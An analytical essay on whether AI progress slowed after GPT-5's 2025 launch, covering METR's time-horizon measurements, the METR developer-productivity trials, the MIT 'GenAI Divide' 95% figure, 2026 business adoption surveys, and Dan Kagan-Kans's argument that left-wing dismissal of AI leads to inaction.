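METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, and for some it relies on expert estimates. AI agents, which are models with tools that work through a task in many steps, then try each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

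p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, a record at the time. That figure refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5 did not have an even chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

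Whether that counts as a slowdown depends on the earlier trend. METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. At the seven-month pace, the best models would have reached about 1 hour 26 minutes by August. At the pace of the previous year or so, roughly a doubling every four months, they would have reached 2 hours 10 minutes, and GPT-5's result was close to that. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend".

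The horizon grew slightly faster after GPT-4 than before it, doubling every 6.7 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every six months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete saw a relative slowdown in the same data because the horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 (nine seconds) to GPT-4 (five minutes) and only 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the first increase took 34 months and the second took 29.

A better objection to the GPT-4 comparison comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It found that difficulty barely rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth from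 GPT-4's five minutes to GPT-5's two hours was within that easier range, so it looks more impressive than it was. The growth since GPT-5 has all been above that range.

METR itself warned against reading too much into the number. The people it times are as new to each task as a recent hire would be, so a two-hour horizon is a poor guide to the work of someone who knows the project well. In the week after GPT-5's launch, METR also published research on code that had passed automatic tests. It found that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, because it lacked proper tests or was poorly written. METR concluded that automatic scoring "may overestimate AI agent real-world performance", as Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reports.

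If automatic scoring overstates every model's ability by about the same amount, the curve is too high but rises at the right rate. If companies train each new model more heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, the overstatement may grow, and the chart would then exaggerate the rate of progress too.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially or that it is hitting a wall, because nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement. This is a good reason to distrust precise claims about the speed of progress, including METR's. It gives much less support to n+1, because if progress had really stalled, scores would stop changing on any reasonable scale.

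### The reading in Washington

On 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, published a post on X titled "A best case scenario for AI?". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints it. Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning predictions that one company's model would reach AGI, improve itself and leave all the others behind. He saw the opposite happening, with leading models scoring similarly, companies repeatedly overtaking each other, and each model developing its own strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took its title from his phrase for this situation.

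Sacks accepted that AI was still improving. He wrote that "none of this is to gainsay the progress", praised strong gains in quality and price, and allowed that the situation could change. But he strongly dismissed the danger. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, highlighted Sacks's line that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sacks's evidence of close competition is a good reason to doubt that one company will pull far ahead, but five competing companies can still build something dangerous.

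Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote more bluntly on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He had a point if "imminent" means within six months, but one cheap-to-run product from one company could not prove that AGI won't arrive within several years.

Transformer's writer, who had also been disappointed by GPT-5 at first, thought these reactions might be the worst result of the launch. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that releasing models gradually gives people and institutions time to adjust. In the writer's view, they had instead drawn the wrong lesson from a badly named product, and people like Sacks might be left with "a false sense of security". Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, reported that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

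### Did any policy change because of it?

Obsolete suggests that a policy change did follow. Soon after Sacks's post, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which American export controls had blocked. The H20 is much worse than Nvidia's best chips at training models but still very good at running them. The Financial Times quoted a think-tank researcher who said that the administration's new drive to spread American AI abroad was "likely due to" a changed belief about how suddenly AGI might arrive.

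The researcher in the Financial Times was guessing at motives, and the dates don't fit the guess well. On 8 August, before Sacks posted, Transformer reported that a backlog of licence applications was delaying H20 shipments to China, so the government had begun to reopen the trade before GPT-5 was released. The deal that gave the government 15% of the sales did come after the post, but White House technology staff reportedly never vetted it, so their views on AGI are unlikely to have led to it.

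Mowshowitz feared as much as anyone that the launch would mislead officials, but he rejected the claim that it had driven their policy. In the same thezvi post, he pointed out that the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months and had already struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. He wrote that GPT-5 was the latest talking point but "it changes nothing". Neither he, Transformer nor Obsolete named a bill or rule that officials dropped because of GPT-5. The launch probably made an existing policy easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

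Not everyone who believed progress had plateaued thought governments could put off regulating AI. Newport ended his essay by calling the slowdown a "reprieve" that people should use to write effective AI regulation, since newer techniques might still bring the disruption that language models had not.

### What the next sixteen months showed

The n+1 forecast soon proved wrong. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on-trend. Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses as its example. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

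| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's time horizon, or just over four doublings in fifteen months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about ten hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, had estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase it so fast. By these figures, that slowdown had not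 begun by November 2026.

The most recent figures are also the least certain. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks in its set that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, and the rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A horizon is also only the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has an even chance of completing. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, but the tasks that it could complete 80% of the time took people only about 70 minutes.

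Scores on other tests also rose. On ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 had trailed Grok 4, Chollet and colleagues (2025) had reported 3% for o3 in May 2025. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, a result from the test's organisers that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best score in the paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues (2025), was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with the help of tools. Tools account for some of that gain, but the score would not have come close to 74.2% if progress had stopped.

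METR also looked for a change in the rate of progress at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period includes GPT-5's launch and the months when commentators saw a plateau.

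The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

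Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even the lowest estimate, though, implies a faster pace than before.

The result is also awkward for Sacks, who had treated the idea of self-improving AI as refuted by events. It showed signs that AI was speeding up its own development, though people still directed the work. His observation about competition has held up better. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, so no company had a large lead.

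### Where the slowdown argument still holds

Newport was right that progress had become uneven, and the reason he gave was roughly correct. Reinforcement learning needs results that can be scored, and a computer can check a proof or a program far more easily than a research plan. The biggest gains since 2025 have come in mathematics and coding, as he might have expected, but he underestimated how far they would go. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to describe as the work of a tuned-up version of earlier models.

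METR's November update also tested models on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the "Princeton school" sceptics, said he was not surprised that models fell short on this kind of work.

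Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration* that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, which are more neatly defined, the best models had about a 50% chance of completing work that would take a person a full working week. That gap is a reason for caution about reading the time-horizon chart as a forecast of whole jobs disappearing. Marcus's claim that companies find the newer models little more useful is a separate matter, which depends on studies of workplaces.

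Progress continued, though unevenly. The same OpenAI figure had been 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. METR's staff rated the evaluations that models designed a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. If AI's judgement stopped improving, people could take some time to notice.

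## Studies of AI at work: the programmer trial and the "95% fail" report

Benchmarks cannot settle Marcus's claim that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones, because it is about value at work. Sceptics who doubt that value often cite two studies from the summer of 2025. METR timed experienced programmers and found that AI tools slowed them down. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI. The METR trial was a careful but small experiment. The MIT figure came from a loose survey, and its best-known version, that 95% of AI pilots fail, does not follow from the data.

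### The programmer trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI makes programmers faster. One found a 56% speed-up, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and models had probably seen many of those in training. Other studies counted lines of code or the number of changes people submitted. Both can rise without more work getting done, for instance because AI writes wordier code.

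In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed real work by 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

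Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each job to decide whether to allow AI. Because the list came first, the use of AI could not change what counted as a job. METR randomised jobs rather than people, so it could compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

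On jobs randomly assigned to allow AI, the programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each job took, including time spent on corrections after another contributor reviewed it. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

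METR's measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so zero would mean that AI made no difference and −50% would mean that it halved the time. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The programmers took longer when they could use AI. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but by the programmers' own forecasts the coin had sent slightly harder jobs to the AI group, and METR adjusted for that.

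The programmers did not notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for predictions, and they were further off, expecting cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at telling long jobs from short ones, so their error was specifically about AI's effect on their time.

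METR labelled screen recordings in ten-second steps to see how the programmers spent their time. With AI, they spent less of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The team considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers trusted the tools too much, the tools were unreliable, and the projects were large, full of unwritten conventions and already very familiar to the people working on them.

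Several of those conditions are unusual. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in code the programmer does not know, and they warned against concluding that AI tools are useless. The size of the slowdown is also very uncertain, because the trial had 16 people and the confidence interval starts at +2%. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured speed is better supported, and it is a reason to doubt every survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them.

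In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant raised another problem. They had kept important or daunting jobs off the list for fear that the coin would forbid AI, and had left out big open-ended jobs where AI might have helped more. They also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

### The follow-up that METR could not finish

That problem undermined the next trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal.

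By then many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without it.

For example, if AI cuts one of a programmer's jobs from ten hours to nine and another from 20 hours to two, it saves 19 of the 30 hours, or 63%. If the programmer keeps the 20-hour job out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%. One participant described avoiding jobs like the second, which AI could finish in two hours and a person in 20.

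METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the speed-up. It cannot say by how much, since the problem affected only a minority of people and jobs. The timings had also become less reliable, because some programmers now did something unrelated while an AI agent worked. METR's best guess, based partly on conversations with the participants, is that AI was helping them more in early 2026 than a year before.

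Optimists soon misused the new numbers. Posts claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, but *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) said it had not. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and got speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on which jobs and programmers are assumed to be missing from it. The higher figures use deliberately generous assumptions. Sceptics who still quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI make a similar mistake, since it describes the tools of early 2025.

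METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

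This pilot is relevant to Marcus's remark because it compares people using two generations of model, and the newer one was much more useful. It cannot show how much AI helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, whose result a computer can time, and models have improved most on that sort of work.

### Where "95%" came from

The other famous number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for AI agents to work together. The report opens by claiming that companies had put $30–40 billion into generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

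Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune (2025), whose coverage helped make the 95% figure famous, described a much bigger study, with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The organisations were not a random sample, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that those willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from the rest, and could be either more adventurous or more cautious.

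The 95% comes from a chart that separates general chatbots such as ChatGPT from tools built for a particular task, such as reading contracts.

| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95% of "failures" include the 40% of organisations that never looked into a task-specific tool and another 40% that looked into one but never tried it. Only 20% ran a pilot, and a quarter of those succeeded. The podcast host Robert Wiblin makes this point in a rebuttal of the statistic. The blogger Sean Goedecke counts only the 60% that looked into a tool, which gives a success rate of 8.3%. A success rate of one pilot in four would not have made headlines. It is still modest, but many new business projects do badly.

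The report's definition of "success" also changes. A note beside the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L means profit and loss). According to an appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and the team measured returns six months after the pilot. The summary describes 5% of tools as having "reached production", meaning everyday use. A tool that saves a department a few hours each week would probably meet the appendix's definition but not the one beside the chart.

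Six months is also a short window, since the report found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. Some of the "failures" may just have been unfinished, and Challapally and colleagues admit that the window could understate success.

The report also describes its figures as "directionally accurate", because they come from interviews rather than company accounts. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it amounts to two or three of them. Three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

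"Zero return" also fits badly with the left-hand column. Two in five organisations had adopted general chatbots, and workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, often without permission. The report treats this as a gain for individuals that doesn't reach company profits, which may be correct, though nobody measured it.

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to how a company works, and say that model quality does not seem to be the cause. They recommend AI agents that learn, connected by frameworks that include NANDA itself, so they had an interest in this diagnosis. In their own survey of obstacles, worries about the quality of the model's output ranked second, after people's unwillingness to adopt new tools, so a sceptic about AI's capability could fairly cite the report on this point.

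The "95% fail" report is still useful as a set of interviews, which suggest that in early 2025 companies rarely took specialised AI products from a demonstration to a use that executives credited with a big effect. It gives no failure rate for pilots in general, and as a single snapshot it can't show whether the technology was improving.

### Profits, adoption and hours in 2026

Larger surveys from 2026 also find little effect on profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. About 37% said AI had made any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, roughly the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant, and that share had not grown either. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more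 productive.

These are opinions, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI. Still, 37% is hard to reconcile with NANDA's claim that 95% get nothing. The two surveys use different standards for success, and the looser standard produces the higher success rate.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. Although most executives used AI regularly, they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, a small gain compared with most of what AI companies promise.

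The US Census Bureau gives much lower figures for adoption, partly because it also surveys very small businesses and asks only about the previous two weeks. The share of businesses that said they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then began asking about AI in any part of the business, and the share jumped to about 18%, so earlier and later figures are not comparable. On the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026.

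Among companies with 250 or more employees, the share using AI in any business function rose from about 30% in February to about 41% in October, according to Census data charted by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The chart adds a year of data to one that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, which seemed to favour the sceptics because it showed AI use at large companies falling. Later figures may be harder to interpret, because since 19 October an executive order has led the Bureau to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

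Scientists report bigger gains than most workers. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and said they put most of that time back into research. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The estimate could also be well off, since METR's programmers were wrong about even the direction of AI's effect on their work. The scientists' reports of what now slows their work are more informative. They describe a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking what AI produces. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI has not helped as much in the laboratory.

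### How a better model can leave profit almost unchanged

A made-up software company shows how these findings fit together. Each new version of its program takes 100 hours of work, 30 for writing code and 70 for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. An hour costs $100 and each version brings in $11,000, so the company makes a $1,000 profit on each one.

In the first year, the company buys an AI tool that writes code twice as fast as its staff. In the second year, a new model writes code ten times as fast as the staff, but produces so much that people need eight more hours to review it. The tool also costs more, as often happens with heavier use. Suppose that 20 out of 100 such companies use AI in the first year and 25 in the second, which is close to the pace in the Census figures.

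| | No AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours writing code | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Hours on everything else | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| Cost of the AI tool | $0 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Profit at a company using AI | $1,000 | $1,300 | $1,400 |
| Share of companies using AI | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Average profit, all companies | $1,000 | $1,060 | $1,100 |

Between the two years, the AI became five times faster at writing code, but average profit rose by less than 4%. If the AI had not improved and five more companies had bought the first year's tool, average profit would have been $1,075. The fivefold improvement therefore added only $25 per version, too little to detect in a survey that asks executives whether AI has affected profit. Competition could hide even that much, since companies that all save money may pass the saving on to customers through lower prices.

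The numbers are invented, so they show only that this can happen, but there are signs that it does. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which programmers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. In the McKinsey survey, about 20% of respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, the "Princeton school" sceptics, have based a general theory on slow adoption.

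The example also gives sceptics some support. Faster coding can never save this company more than 30 hours per version, so the gains stay small until AI can also review and decide, or the company reorganises its work. Some companies may be closer to that than others. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But an AI developer does far more work that a computer can check than a hospital or a builder does.

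### What the sceptics have right

More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the sceptics are right that most companies cannot point to much profit from AI. They are also right that people overrate it, as METR's programmers did, and as did managers who expected it to cut jobs. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a decline a year later. In the Census Bureau's survey of winter 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

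None of this shows that AI has stopped improving. McKinsey's profit figure stayed flat during a year when the best models became able to complete tasks many times longer than before, so profit is a poor gauge of capability, at least over a year or two. Profit also depends on how many companies use AI, what they use it for, what it costs and what the rest of the work involves. The 2025 studies also describe only the tools of that year. A workplace study would support the stagnation claim only if it compared older and newer models on similar work and found no difference, and METR's small pilot found a large one.

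The value claim could still turn out to be right. The best evidence for it would be companies that had used AI widely for several years, reorganised their work around it and still saw no gain. The 6% that McKinsey classes as high performers are the group to watch, because they are more likely to have redesigned their work in this way. Their number has not grown, which is mildly discouraging for optimists.

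A crash in AI shares would not prove that AI is all hype either, because the companies building it need enormous profits to justify their spending. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) reported that the five largest cloud companies were on track to invest more than $650 billion combined this year. They could lose a great deal of money on technology that works if they build too many data centres or if competition leaves most of the benefit with their customers. Internet shares crashed in 2000, and people went on to use the internet far more. Investors also react to weak evidence. Technology shares fell sharply in August 2025 after the NANDA figure spread, although Kahn (2025) observed in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the reasons NANDA gave for the failures had less to do with the technology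 itself. A crash could still slow AI progress, because investors' money pays for much of the computing power behind new models, but that would not mean progress had already stopped before the crash.

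## "The Left Is Missing Out on AI": the argument that dismissal leads to inaction

If sceptics are wrong about what AI can do, how much their mistake matters depends on what people do, or fail to do, because of it. In February 2026 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer, a newsletter about AI, that it matters a great deal, because the American left had persuaded itself that AI was a fraud and so had stopped preparing for it. His essay is the clearest statement of the inaction argument. He documents the dismissal well but has much less evidence of the inaction.

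### What Kagan-Kans argued

The essay opens with Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the left had given up its part in discussing humanity's long-term future. Kagan-Kans then gives examples of dismissal. Will Menaker, a host of the podcast Chapo Trap House, answered a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China got time travel first. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, called AI a "word guessing program". The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 had all printed versions of this description, and a social media post saying that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" had more than 70,000 likes.

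Kagan-Kans traces this dismissal to Bender's argument that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. He thinks most people who repeat the argument at third hand mistake a philosophical position for a measurement of what AI can do. To explain why the left hears so little else, he draws on a theory from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge. Researchers who expect fast progress tend to move to companies, which have the computing power they need, while the doubters stay at universities. People who trust universities and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from doubters. The theory is plausible, but the essay supports it with interviews, not figures.

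Kagan-Kans doesn't think the suspicion is foolish. Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project, reminded him that the technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency, which Bruenig considers useless for production. Company heads also invite disbelief when they say their product might destroy the world and then build it. Kagan-Kans objects to people going from distrusting the sellers to dismissing the product.

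He lists several consequences of dismissing AI. Whoever takes up a big issue first sets the terms of debate. Democratic political consultants are falling behind, with 28% using AI daily for work compared with 44% of Republican ones. Dean Ball, who had recently left a job writing AI policy at the White House, told him that a movement that wants an effective state should be asking how AI could improve public services.

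"The Left Is Missing Out on AI" argues that dismissing AI leads the left to wait for the bubble to burst when it could be writing rules or preparing. "If AI is fake, nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth," Kagan-Kans writes. As an example of this dismissal, he cites n+1's forecast that progress would stall, published weeks before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released much better models.

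Others had made parts of this argument before him. In December 2023 Danilo Campos, quoted in *The average AI criticism has gotten lazy, and that's dangerous*, warned that critics who called AI useless risked letting OpenAI grow into a monopoly bigger than Standard Oil. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* criticized the left for giving up a chance to shape the technology by not engaging.

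### The argument in steps

Kagan-Kans never sets out the argument formally. His conclusion that the public is worse off because some writers think AI is fake depends on four assumptions.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | What the essay offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical beliefs reach people who shape policy | Surveys of legislators, their staff and their advisers | Magazines, podcasts and social media posts |
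| Those people would otherwise press for rules | People who changed their minds about AI's abilities and then about rules | Nothing direct |
| The rules would help | Results from similar rules already in force | A few ideas, such as treaties and a basic income |
| Delay is costly, because AI improves while laws are written | The speed of progress, the time that laws take and the harm done meanwhile | The n+1 forecast and the models that overtook it |

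Kagan-Kans himself supplies the best evidence against the idea that sceptical beliefs reach lawmakers. He names Senator Bernie Sanders, who was warning about AI's dangers and complaining that Congress barely discussed them, and Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who was running for Congress on a platform heavy on AI regulation. Bores said that the people who approached him were worried about what AI could do and did not dismiss it. Kagan-Kans concludes that left-of-centre politicians are doing better than left-wing intellectuals, which is a large concession because legislators are the ones who vote on laws. Bores's campaign also became a contest over AI policy. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* put spending on the race by two rival groups at $2.55 million, with the group that wants stronger safeguards backing him.

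There are some signs of dismissal among people closer to power. Ball, as quoted in *AI 162 visions of mythos*, thought the claim that AI is hype was still common among academics and "center-left policy types". Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity campaigns for AI rules in California, wrote in *The Critics are Right* that anyone who works on AI policy on the left must admit the sentiment is widespread there. Her account carries weight because she is describing her own side. These people brief legislators and draft bills for them, so their beliefs could matter even if the legislators know better. But nobody in these sources has counted how many of them hold this view, and surveys would be better evidence than anecdotes.

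### Would believers press for rules?

The argument's weakest step is its assumption that people who took AI seriously would demand regulation. Kagan-Kans presents the American right as more alert to AI, since nearly all of it agrees that the technology is not fake. Yet the right held the White House, and he admits that its influential members often made poor AI policy. Seven months later, *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) described "a developing right-wing consensus" that fear of AI is "dumb if not dastardly". Day, a senior editor at The American Conservative, disagrees with that consensus, and the magazine's staff are split. A person can easily think that AI is powerful and still want no limits on it, for instance because they want their own country to have it first.

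Belief in AI's power may even hinder regulation. The scientific journal Nature argued in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Fear can also paralyse people. One reader, commenting on an essay about AI by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, agreed with every warning and described feeling like a deer in headlights.

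Plenty of people who doubt AI's abilities still want the government to act. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, doubts that generative AI can replace workers on any meaningful scale, but discusses public ownership of the technology in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the socialist economist Marty Hart-Landsberg rejects the industry's promises as hype and spends much of the piece on how to resist AI.

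"If AI is fake, nothing needs to be done" is also bad logic. Governments make drug companies prove that medicines work because people sell ones that don't. If a company sells software that rejects job applicants more or less at random, the applicants need protection from it even though it is useless. People can consistently call AI useless and warn that the powerful will use it to oppress everyone, because bad tools can oppress people too. Kagan-Kans finds this combination puzzling, as does the conservative columnist Ross Douthat in *The left need sharper AI politics*.

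If AI is fake, the reason for certain measures disappears, namely testing models for dangerous abilities, planning for mass unemployment and negotiating treaties. Germany's left-wing party Die Linke gives a hint of this. Its 2025 election manifesto called for sharing the benefits of AI and automation fairly, but only at the end of 60 pages. Tobias Woelki, who handles digital issues for the party, told Kayser-Bril that it had concentrated on discrimination and surveillance by algorithms because these were more tangible. So the inaction argument is easier to defend in a narrower form, that doubting AI's abilities changes which rules people ask for.

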